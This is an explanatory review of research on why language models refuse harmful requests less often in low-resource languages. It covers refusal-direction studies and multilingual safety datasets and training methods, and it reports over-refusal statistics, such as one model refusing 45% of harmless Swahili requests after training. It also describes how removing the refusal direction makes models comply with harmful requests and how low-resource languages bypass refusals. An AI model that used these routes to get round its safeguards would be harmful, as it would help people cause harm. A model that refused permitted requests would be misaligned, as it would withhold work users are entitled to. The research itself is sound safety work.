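Shen and colleagues sorted languages by how many linguistic resources exist for them in general, not by their share of Llama-2's pretraining data. Mandarin accounts for 12.66% of the documents in FineWeb-2, second only to Russian, according to *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual open model. But Mandarin made up only 0.13% of Llama-2's pretraining data, according to the XSafety paper. *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), Meta's report on the model, shows how other languages compare.

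| Language | Share of Llama-2's pretraining data (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 89.70 |
| German | 0.17 |
| French | 0.16 |
| Swedish | 0.15 |
| Chinese | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.13 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 |
| Korean | 0.06 |
| Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Arabic, Hindi | Not listed (below 0.005) |

Llama-2's training data contained slightly more Swedish than Chinese, although Swedish has only about ten million speakers. *MEXA* (2024), a study of how well English-centred models handle other languages, suggests that developers sometimes deliberately reduce the share of non-Latin scripts, and gives Llama-2 as an example. The largest category in Llama-2's data after English, at 8.38%, was "unknown", which is partly computer code.

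By this measure, Mandarin, Spanish, Portuguese and French were all scarce in Llama-2. English's share of the data was 690 times Mandarin's, and Mandarin's was at least 26 times Hausa's. If refusal depended only on the amount of text, English and Mandarin should differ widely. The chat model's harmful rate was 30% in English, 43% in Mandarin, 49% in Hausa and 44% in Kamba. Spanish had the same share of the data as Mandarin but a rate of 36%, and Portuguese had less data but a rate of 35%.

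These figures are consistent with pretraining playing a role, since the four lesser high-resource languages did better as a group than the five low-resource ones, but they don't support a simple proportional rule. Spanish and Portuguese may also have been helped by their alphabet, their closeness to English, or the make-up of Meta's safety data, whose languages Meta has not published. Touvron and colleagues report that more than 350 people took part in red-teaming, all of which targeted English outputs, although the testers wrote some prompts in other languages. The official chat model was probably trained on too little Mandarin text and too few Mandarin safety examples, so its results can't separate the effects of the two shortages.

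Comparing models doesn't support the proportional rule either. In the XSafety paper, Wang and colleagues estimate that Chinese made up 3.45% of the pretraining data for Google's PaLM-2, about 27 times its share for Llama-2, yet the two models had almost the same gap between English and Mandarin on XSafety. The comparison is limited because the PaLM-2 estimate is rough and the two companies trained their models for safety in different ways.

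### The refusal direction

Studies of a model's internal activations can help show whether it fails to detect the harm in a request, which points to pretraining as the source of the gap, or detects the harm and answers anyway, which points to safety training.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the space of these numbers. To compute it, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model and record the activations at the same layer and position. They average each set and subtract:

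refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. If the harmless prompts average (1, 2) and the harmful ones (4, 6), the refusal direction is the difference, (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A prompt's score along this direction comes from multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction, adding the products and dividing by the length. The harmless average scores (1×3 + 2×4)/5 = 2.2 and the harmful average 7.2. A new prompt at (2, 3) scores 3.6, which is closer to the harmless average, so the model is less likely to refuse it.

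Arditi and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects behaviour or merely accompanies it. When they removed it from the activations, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful English instructions lost most of their ability to refuse. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to other languages. The Munich group, which is separate from the XSafety team, built PolyRefuse, a set of harmful and harmless English prompts machine-translated into 13 languages, and tested models from several families. Removing a refusal direction computed from English prompts led models to comply with most harmful requests in every language tested. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect. The directions for different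 languages were also roughly parallel.

Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English and 11.9% in Mandarin. Google's Gemma-2-9B complied with 56.6% in Yoruba, 0.4% in English and 3.1% in Mandarin. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues classify Yoruba as safety-misaligned and warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

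If the same direction controls refusal in every language, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues argue that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points form tight, well-separated groups. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.22 in German. But the score doesn't explain the worst case, Yoruba. It was higher there (0.32) than in German, although the model complied with only 3.5% of the German requests.

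### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reached a much bleaker conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026). They built LoDNA, a set of harmful questions in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English set and then rewrote each question to suit the local setting, so each question has a literal and a culturally adapted version.

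Oppong and colleagues computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in English, then did the same in each African language. They asked how much of the English difference the other language reproduced. Their measure, the retained component, is:

retained component = (English difference · other language's difference) / (English difference · English difference) × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A value of 100 means that harmful prompts in the other language shift the activations as far along the English direction as English ones do. Zero means no shift along it, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way. These are the values for the literal translations at the sixteenth layer of three open models:

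| Language | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and half are negative. The clear exception is Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the models' answers also judged Llama's refusals comparatively better in Swahili. Cultural adaptation changed the values little, with Swahili in Llama at 27.7%.

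Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Their main evidence is a comparison, within the same language, of how the model's representations of literal and culturally adapted harmful prompts each differ from those of harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the two differences is 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means that they point the same way. Part of this similarity arises because both differences subtract the same set of harmless prompts. The comparison also isn't between Hausa and English, so it can't show that the model understood a Hausa request as it would the English one.

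Oppong and colleagues also cite a fluent, compliant answer that Mistral gave in Swahili, which they take as proof that the model understood the request. But the reviewer, in a note printed with the example, found that the model had only a limited understanding of one version of the prompt and none of the other. Across all the languages, the models gave a set of standard refusal phrases a combined probability of only about 1%. That figure excludes refusals that were worded differently or in an unexpected language, and the models often switched languages. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and limited to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

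### Can both findings be right?

Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so different models can't explain the disagreement. The choice of languages explains some of it, because models usually refuse in nearly all the languages in PolyRefuse but not in the African languages in LoDNA.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested this by repeating the Munich procedure in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one and controlled refusal in most of the languages tested. The Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged from the English one and had no reliable effect in any language, including their own.

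A refusal direction comes from comparing prompts that the model tends to refuse with prompts that it doesn't, so if the model refuses almost nothing in Tajik, the comparison has few refusals to draw on. Yet adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful prompts from 92% to 43% in Tajik and from 88% to 41% in Bashkir. The mechanism for refusing is therefore partly available in these languages, even though such prompts seldom activate it.

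The two findings are compatible up to a point. Wang and colleagues asked whether changing the activations along the English direction changes refusal in another language, while Oppong and colleagues asked whether harmful prompts in that language shift the activations this way on their own. One direction can control refusal in every language even when harmful prompts in Hausa barely move the activations along it.

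Differences in method probably exaggerated the contrast. When computing a direction, Wang and colleagues kept only those harmful prompts that the model leaned towards refusing, while Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter. The harmless prompts in LoDNA also came from different sources: a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences for Twi, Cohere's Aya dataset for Hausa and Swahili, and a separate safety dataset for English. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi may therefore partly reflect the difference between questions and ordinary sentences, which is unrelated to harm.

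In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic, with the same harmful and harmless prompts translated into each. They computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and tested whether it could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in other languages. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance.

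A high AUC can coexist with a low retained component. Suppose harmful prompts score ten points above harmless ones in English but only one point above in Swahili. The retained component is then 10%, but if scores within each Swahili group vary by only a fraction of a point, the direction still separates the two groups almost perfectly. Aziz and colleagues did find that harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower and require more of the direction to be added before a model refuses them.

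A small signal doesn't explain the negative values. In Llama, the harmful Amharic prompts fell on the harmless side in LoDNA, but Aziz and colleagues found them on the harmful side. The two groups looked at different layers of Llama, but at almost the same layer of Qwen2.5. Oppong and colleagues also used a direction derived from English alone. The choice of harmless prompts seems the most likely reason for the conflict. Running the LoDNA measure on translations of the same harmless prompts in every language would test this.

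### Recognising harm and acting on it

Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm in low-resource languages but often fail to act on it. This would mean that safety behaviour mainly needs recalibration. Consistent with this, one or two examples of each class in the target language often made their harmfulness classifier more accurate.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (September 2026) challenges this conclusion. PolyRefuse takes its harmless prompts from everyday instructions that have little in common with the harmful ones, so a model could tell the two sets apart by topic or by a few alarming words without understanding what the user wants. The study therefore replaced the harmless prompts with ones worded like harmful requests and reran the same kind of test with classifiers trained on English.

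On Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUC fell by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in other high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. A fall of 0.276 would take a classifier from ranking 90% of pairs correctly to about 62%. A second model, Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern. Much of the apparent recognition of harm in low-resource languages may therefore have been recognition of certain words.

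The argument that models recognize harmful prompts but fail to refuse them is stronger for languages the model knows better. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined one multilingual model in English and several Indic languages. In the middle layers, the directions that mark a prompt as harmful were nearly the same across languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 between English and the Indic languages. The change in activations that accompanies refusal came mostly in later layers and was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. Detecting harm and producing a refusal were thus largely separate steps, so a model can detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse more often in one than in the other.

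The internal evidence therefore supports different explanations for different languages. Safety training is the more likely weak point in languages where a model can distinguish harmful prompts from closely matched harmless ones. If the model instead relies on a few familiar words, it probably needs a better command of the language, and training it on more refusals alone may make it reject any prompt that contains those words.

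### How refusal changes with the amount of data

Few developers publish the mix of languages in their training data, so researchers usually estimate it from each language's share of web text. Aziz and colleagues grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl and averaged the refusal rates of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Harmful requests refused (%) |
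|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 10, including English, Mandarin and Polish | 87.9 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 7, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai | 78.9 |
| Below 0.1% | 6, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba | 43.9 |

Refusal drops by 9 points between the top two groups and by 35 between the lower two. If the pattern is real, extra text helps most in languages that have very little, and only slightly in those already reasonably well covered. The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the lowest group, so they still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human reviewers 92.5% of the time and tended to overcount refusals.

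Three points give only a rough curve, and refusal rates depend about as much on the model as on the language group. In the six lowest-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful requests and Qwen only 28.8%. Gemma may have been trained on more text in these languages or received more safety training in them, but the web counts can't show which. Some individual languages also fit the curve poorly. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, but only 10.0% in Thai, which has much less text online than Japanese.

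Ivanova's results fit the resource classes of Joshi and colleagues better. Compliance rose as the class fell, from English in class 5 to Belarusian in class 3, Yoruba in class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik in class 1. But Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which probably helps a model understand it. Tajik had the highest compliance rate, even though it is largely mutually intelligible with Persian. This may be because Tajik is written in Cyrillic, so the model can't easily use what it learned from Persian in Arabic script. With so few languages, it is hard to separate the effects of the amount of text available, similarity to other languages, and script.

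An experiment could separate them by changing only the amount of data. Touvron and colleagues did this with safety data for Llama-2, training six versions on between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed. More safety data steadily improved safety scores and left average helpfulness about the same, but over-refusal rose. They did not break the results down by language.

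Researchers have also varied the amount of pretraining text in a single language, but to measure ability, not safety. *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024) trained Llama-2 further on different proportions of a Lithuanian web collection and tested each version on a translated knowledge exam. No published study appears to have done the same for refusal, so the evidence linking the amount of text to safety still comes from comparing languages that differ in many other ways.

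The missing experiment would give copies of one model different amounts of Hausa text, then put each through the same safety training, once with Hausa examples and once without. If refusal in Hausa rose with the amount of text even without Hausa safety examples, pretraining would be the main constraint. If it rose only when those examples were included, the main constraint would be safety training. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a new language after safety training can weaken its safeguards, even when the new text is harmless, so the order of the stages matters.

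## 2024 to 2026: adding safety data in more languages

If a model complies with harmful requests in Hausa because its training data contained no Hausa refusals, its developer needs examples of such refusals, and very few exist. Researchers have had models generate them, paid native speakers to write them, and adapted English ones. They also had to keep the model from learning to refuse harmless requests. A test made up only of harmful requests doesn't detect this problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

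### Generated and human-written examples

Deng and colleagues, who built MultiJail, proposed a method called Self-Defence that needs no human annotators. The model starts from a few English examples and writes more, pairing harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. It then translates both kinds into the target languages, and the developer fine-tunes it on the combined set. They reported that ChatGPT gave substantially fewer unsafe answers after this training, but that a larger share of safety examples made it less useful. The method is cheap, but because the model writes and translates the examples itself, they are probably worst in the languages it handles least well.

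For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, Cohere had people write harmful prompts in eight languages and label each harm as global or local. A slur that only one country's speakers would understand is a local harm, and a collection translated from English is unlikely to contain it. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, describe the collection as the first human-annotated one of its kind.

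Aakanksha and colleagues compared two ways of training on such data, with different proportions of safety examples, and reported fewer harmful answers at little cost in general quality. One was supervised fine-tuning. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting version:

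margin = β × [ln(refusal's new probability ÷ its old probability) − ln(harmful answer's new probability ÷ its old probability)]

loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−margin)))

The constant β controls how close the model stays to its starting version. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with β at 0.1 the margin rises to 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Training continues to adjust the model to lower the loss. This method doesn't use a separate reward model, the component that failed in low-resource languages when Shen and colleagues trained one.

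### Refusal in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues used DPO to test whether refusals learned in one language carry over to others. They started with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that complied with most harmful requests because other people had removed their refusal direction.

The RefusEU dataset covers twelve European languages. Language models generated harmful requests directly in each language, and the researchers kept those that two safety classifiers both labelled unsafe. A normal Llama model wrote a refusal to each request, and a version that does not refuse wrote a harmful answer. This gave 2,889 training pairs per language, plus 1,400 separate test requests. In a manual audit of 1,200 samples, all the refusals were valid.

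The researchers trained each model on four mixes of languages. The table gives average unsafe-response rates, with Meta's own safety-trained models for comparison. The "other six" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | 8B, six high-resource (%) | 8B, other six (%) | 70B, six high-resource (%) | 70B, other six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
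| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| Eleven languages, no English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's own training | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

In Krasnodębska and colleagues' results, training on all twelve languages gave the lowest rates only on the larger model, though they write that it did so on both. On the smaller model, that mix had the highest overall average of the four mixes, 3.5%, and the mix without English had the lowest, 2.1%.

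The larger model provides the best evidence that English examples alone are not enough. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. But the English set had only a twelfth as many examples, so some of the improvement may have come from having more examples rather than more languages.

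English-only training seemed to work well on the smaller model, but the share of answers in the user's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal to a Slovak question still withholds the harmful material, though it may not help the person who asked.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time and found that transfer between languages was uneven. English examples lowered the Latvian rate from 53.9% to 6.2%, while Latvian examples lowered it only to 8.1% and left the English rate at 35%. Transfer was better between closely related languages. After training on Czech, the rate was 3.9% in Polish and 6.1% in Slovak, but 18.8% in Latvian.

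These models had learned to refuse before someone removed the ability, so the new training may have restored old behaviour more than it taught anything new. That would help explain why fewer than 3,000 English examples had such a large effect in Latvian. The languages are also fairly well resourced (Aziz and colleagues put Polish in their top group, with more than 1% of Common Crawl), so the results can't show what would happen in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

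The models lost little knowledge, with average scores on a translated exam falling by about 0.3 points or less under every mix. Fluency and correctness declined more on the smaller model, mostly in the six less-resourced languages. The main results don't include how often the models refused harmless requests, which is a serious omission because the preferred answer to every training prompt was a refusal.

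### A template with two endings

In October 2026, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag described, in *How I Aligned Your Model*, a way to produce safety data in many languages together with harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The method also avoids the problem that well-behaved models often refuse to translate harmful requests, even for safety research.

Their method first removes the words that make an English request harmful. Take an invented request for a friendly message inviting the neighbours to join a violent extremist group. The group is the only harmful part, so a model replaces it with a labelled slot:

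"Write a friendly message inviting my neighbours to join ORGANISATION."

This template contains nothing harmful, so a model will translate it into Swahili. The same model then fills the slot in Swahili, with a violent group to make a request that should be refused and with the village choir to make one that should be answered. Only the organisation differs in this matched pair, so a model can't get both right by reacting to the phrase "inviting my neighbours to join" and has to recognise what the organisation is.

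In a culturally adapted prompt, the slot holds something that speakers of the language would recognise, such as an extremist group active where they live. These names come from a "cultural card", a list of local groups, events and sensitive topics that a model compiles for each language.

A judge model checks the results at several stages. For one set of templates, it accepted 61% of the proposed harmless versions, and about three quarters of those it rejected were still unsafe. Cultural adaptation was harder, and the judge found a suitable local name for only about 28% of templates.

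The dataset, MSafeTemp, has two parts. The first, for training, contains about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, made from 2,500 English seeds, but the prompts made from 500 of those seeds are held back for testing. The second, for testing only, contains 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, made from 200 seeds from HarmBench, a public safety test. Results in the 16 languages that appear only in the second part show whether refusal carries over to languages without any safety examples.

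### Gains and costs of template training

Neuwinger and colleagues trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning to refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, with general instruction data making up about three quarters of the mix. The second was DPO on each model's own answers, which ranked refusals above harmful answers and helpful answers above needless refusals.

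The second stage mostly trained for helpfulness. For Apertus, a Swiss model built for many languages, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs involved harmless requests, because the model rarely gave harmful answers that could be used for training after it had been fine-tuned.

The table shows averages over the non-English languages in the HarmBench set. Over-refusal here is the share of harmless matched prompts that the model refused.

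| Model | Harmful, before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After DPO (%) | Over-refusal, before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Both Apertus models became safer and less prone to over-refusal. Llama became much safer, with only slightly more over-refusal on these pairs. The safety gap nearly disappeared for Olmo, which the American institute Ai2 trained mostly on English. Its harmful rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3% in English and from 21.5% to 2.9% in other languages. But the share of harmless requests it refused stayed at about 10% in English and rose from 2.7% to 19.8% in the other languages.

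The models also became less capable. Llama's score on a school mathematics test fell from 84.0 to 68.5, and its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 72.0 to 63.6. Apertus-8B kept its knowledge score but lost about 12 points in mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the losses came from the quality of their general instruction data and from fine-tuning too aggressively. On a separate English over-refusal test, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, an increase that hardly showed in the matched pairs. Part of that increase may be justified, since the study's judge rated about a fifth of the test's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful.

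The over-refusal rates on the matched pairs may also be overestimates. Native or fluent speakers who checked prompts in 11 languages agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. When they disagreed with a harmless label, it was often because the softened prompt still sounded harmful. Two other judge models agreed only moderately with the main judge on which answers were unsafe, mostly because the main judge was stricter, but training also reduced harmful answers according to both models' ratings.

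Another weakness is that the training and test prompts came from the same pipeline, which probably favours the trained models. On MultiJail, a more independent test that human translators produced, Llama's average harmful rate outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%. In the test's three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), it fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. Llama therefore improved on this test too, but it had much less room to do so.

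Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with RefusEU on MultiJail. The model gave harmful answers to 0.0% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, although its safety examples were all in European languages. Its safety training may have transferred very well to these languages, or the model may refuse nearly anything suspicious. It is impossible to tell which without an over-refusal rate.

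### Sixteen languages without safety examples

The template training also worked in languages that it left out. These are the average rates for translated HarmBench prompts, before training and after both stages:

| Model | 43 trained languages, harmful (%) | 16 languages left out, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |

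Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the models learned a refusal behaviour that carries across languages. The averages support this, but many of the 16 languages are easy cases. Bosnian is largely mutually intelligible with Croatian and Serbian, which are both in the training data, and Galician is very close to Portuguese.

Hausa and Zulu are harder tests because they have no such close relative among the training languages. On Apertus, the rate of harmful responses fell from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, while the other 14 languages averaged 1.4% after training. This suggests that developers may need safety examples in only one or two languages from a closely related group, but that Hausa and Zulu probably need their own.

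### Transferring refusal with little or no new text

Some researchers have tried to avoid the shortage of examples by changing how a model learns or by editing the model itself. One method, MPO, tries to transfer a model's preference for safe answers from one language to another. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it consistently beat standard preference methods in its developers' tests. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail, its rate of harmful answers outside English was 3.9%, slightly higher than the original model's 3.3%. They used the same judge for both models, but it was different from the one used for the published MultiJail results.

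Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, can make models easier to jailbreak. In a study that Lemofouet and colleagues review, researchers trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Resistance to jailbreaks improved overall, but when the researchers kept every answer, jailbreak success rose by as much as 16.6 points in some cases. The cause was ambiguous answers that partly refused and partly complied. Filtering these out made the increase smaller.

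Other methods edit the model's internal numbers. One moves layers important for safety from a well-trained model into a model specialised in a low-resource language. Another finds the small set of weights responsible for safety behaviour and uses it to correct how the model represents harmful requests in low-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues report that both methods reduced harmful answers with little loss of general ability. These edits don't need a large collection of Hausa refusals, but they depend on the model representing Hausa requests well enough for the correction to apply.

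### What "covers this language" turned out to mean

According to published descriptions, there is already a fair amount of safety data in African languages. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru checked what it contains for Hausa, Swahili and French in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026). They examined each language's part of a dataset separately and compared the published description with the files a developer could download.

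The paper gives the number of resources as both 20 and 21. It names 21, but one is a study that retested existing prompts without releasing new data, which leaves 20 datasets. Many contain more than one of the languages, so the audit has 25 entries: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. These totals include a Hausa dataset that the authors say they dropped. Its developers advertised 17,150 labelled posts but never released them.

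Safety data in Hausa was often more limited than it appeared. The paper on TukaBench, a test of jailbreaks in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release has 300. A machine translated the prompts from English and native speakers then corrected them, although secondary descriptions suggest that native speakers wrote them.

UbuntuGuard, a collection of safety policies and conversations, put Hausa and Swahili through the same process, so the two can be compared directly. Its developers set 70 as the lowest acceptable score for translation quality. The Swahili policies scored 93.3 and the Hausa policies 66.4, but the developers released both. Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the translation system could handle Hausa well and failed mainly on formal documents. One native speaker had reviewed twenty samples in each language.

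Swahili has more entries than French, but much of its data is the same text under different names. One hate-speech resource combines three older collections into 101,014 labelled items, and three other datasets in the audit contain some of the same posts. Adding up the published sizes would count many posts more than once.

Onuoha and colleagues also checked which of six categories of harm have original, untranslated text in each language. French and Swahili each have it for four, and Hausa has it for two, hate speech and harassment. Neither Swahili nor Hausa has original text on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no translated text on self-harm either. The amount of text online doesn't fully explain the pattern. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers collected posts about an election, while French has none.

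Developers can't use much of this material to train a chatbot to refuse requests. Most of the original Hausa and Swahili data consists of posts that people have labelled as hateful, abusive or false. These posts are useful for training a filter, but they don't include requests paired with answers that a chatbot could learn to imitate. The audit lists collections of prompts with responses for French but none for Hausa or Swahili. The nearest equivalent is UbuntuGuard, whose conversations are synthetic and machine-translated. A developer could therefore find several datasets that cover Hausa and still have almost no Hausa refusals to train on.

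Only one person assessed each entry in the audit, and the search was not exhaustive. The audit also predates MSafeTemp, which adds many Swahili training prompts but has only test prompts for Hausa and 15 other languages.

### Safety training where text is scarce

Shen and colleagues found that safety training helped less in low-resource languages, and some later researchers therefore expect it to help little wherever pretraining text is scarce. The template study includes five African languages with relatively little text online, three of which are in the training data. Each cell shows the rate, in percent, on translated HarmBench prompts before training and after both stages.

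| Language | In training data | Apertus, harmful | Apertus, over-refusal | Llama, harmful | Llama, over-refusal | Olmo, harmful | Olmo, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9 → 1.4 | 7.1 → 10.5 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 45.1 |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 27.3 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 0.0 → 14.7 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 0.6 → 9.7 |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 4.5 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
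| Hausa | No | 11.1 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 0.0 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 10.4 → 7.7 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 1.2 → 13.7 |
| Zulu | No | 12.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 0.3 → 10.1 |

The harmful rate fell in 14 of the 15 cases, often by more than 80%. Safety training can therefore help in such languages, at least for these models. They are newer than the Llama-2 that Shen and colleagues used and are probably better at these languages. The template study also used far more safety data than Shen and colleagues did.

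The results better fit a weaker claim, that a poor grasp of a language limits what safety training can achieve. In Swahili, Llama gave far fewer harmful answers and refused no more harmless requests than before, so it had learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Olmo gave harmful answers even less often in Swahili, but it also refused 45% of harmless requests. It seems to have learned to refuse certain kinds of Swahili sentence without a good enough grasp of the language to distinguish the harmful ones. Apertus shows a milder version of this in Yoruba, where it now refuses 27% of harmless requests. Both results are successes at preventing misuse, but perhaps not for speakers whose harmless requests are refused.

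Olmo's result in Amharic is stranger, because its harmful rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training that included Amharic refusals. Olmo may have understood too little Amharic before the training to give harmful help. The training also included many helpful answers, so it may have taught Olmo to respond in Amharic before it had learned when to refuse. Its over-refusal rate of zero is consistent with this explanation, but Neuwinger and colleagues don't investigate the cause. Some of their rates for single languages may also be based on few answers, so the table's overall pattern is more reliable than its individual figures.

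The study doesn't show how much pretraining text is enough, because it didn't vary the amount. It also didn't include any language as poorly documented as Kamba, where Shen and colleagues found almost no benefit from translated safety examples. The template method would face an earlier problem in such a language, because it needs a model that can translate the template and fill the slot correctly.

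## 2025 and 2026: how close Mandarin and other widely written languages have come to English

The template study used small open models. For larger commercial models, some of the most detailed figures by language come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, added languages other than English to its refusal tests in November 2025. In the results by language it has published since then, scores for Mandarin and five other widely written languages are within two points of those for English, and often slightly higher.

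The safety gap may have closed for these languages, but these results are limited evidence of that because Anthropic tested its own models, most of the requests are easy to refuse, and the prompts have changed from one card to the next.

### Anthropic's results for English and Mandarin

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes testing each model with single requests that plainly break the company's usage rules. Anthropic translates the same prompts into Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, which it chose for their popularity and their variety of scripts and sentence structures. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, adds Hindi. Anthropic measures over-refusal with a separate set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects.

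Anthropic reports the share of answers that are harmless, meaning that they don't help with the requested harm. The table shows the remaining share, which takes the same form as the unsafe-response rates from earlier studies. Unclear answers presumably count as harmless, but they are probably rare in languages that Claude knows this well. A positive gap means that the model was less safe in Mandarin.

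| Card | Model | English, harmful (%) | Mandarin, harmful (%) | Gap (points) | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.1 | 1.24 | 0.77 | −0.47 | November rows only |
| Nov 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 0.81 | November rows only |
| Nov 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.24 | November rows only |
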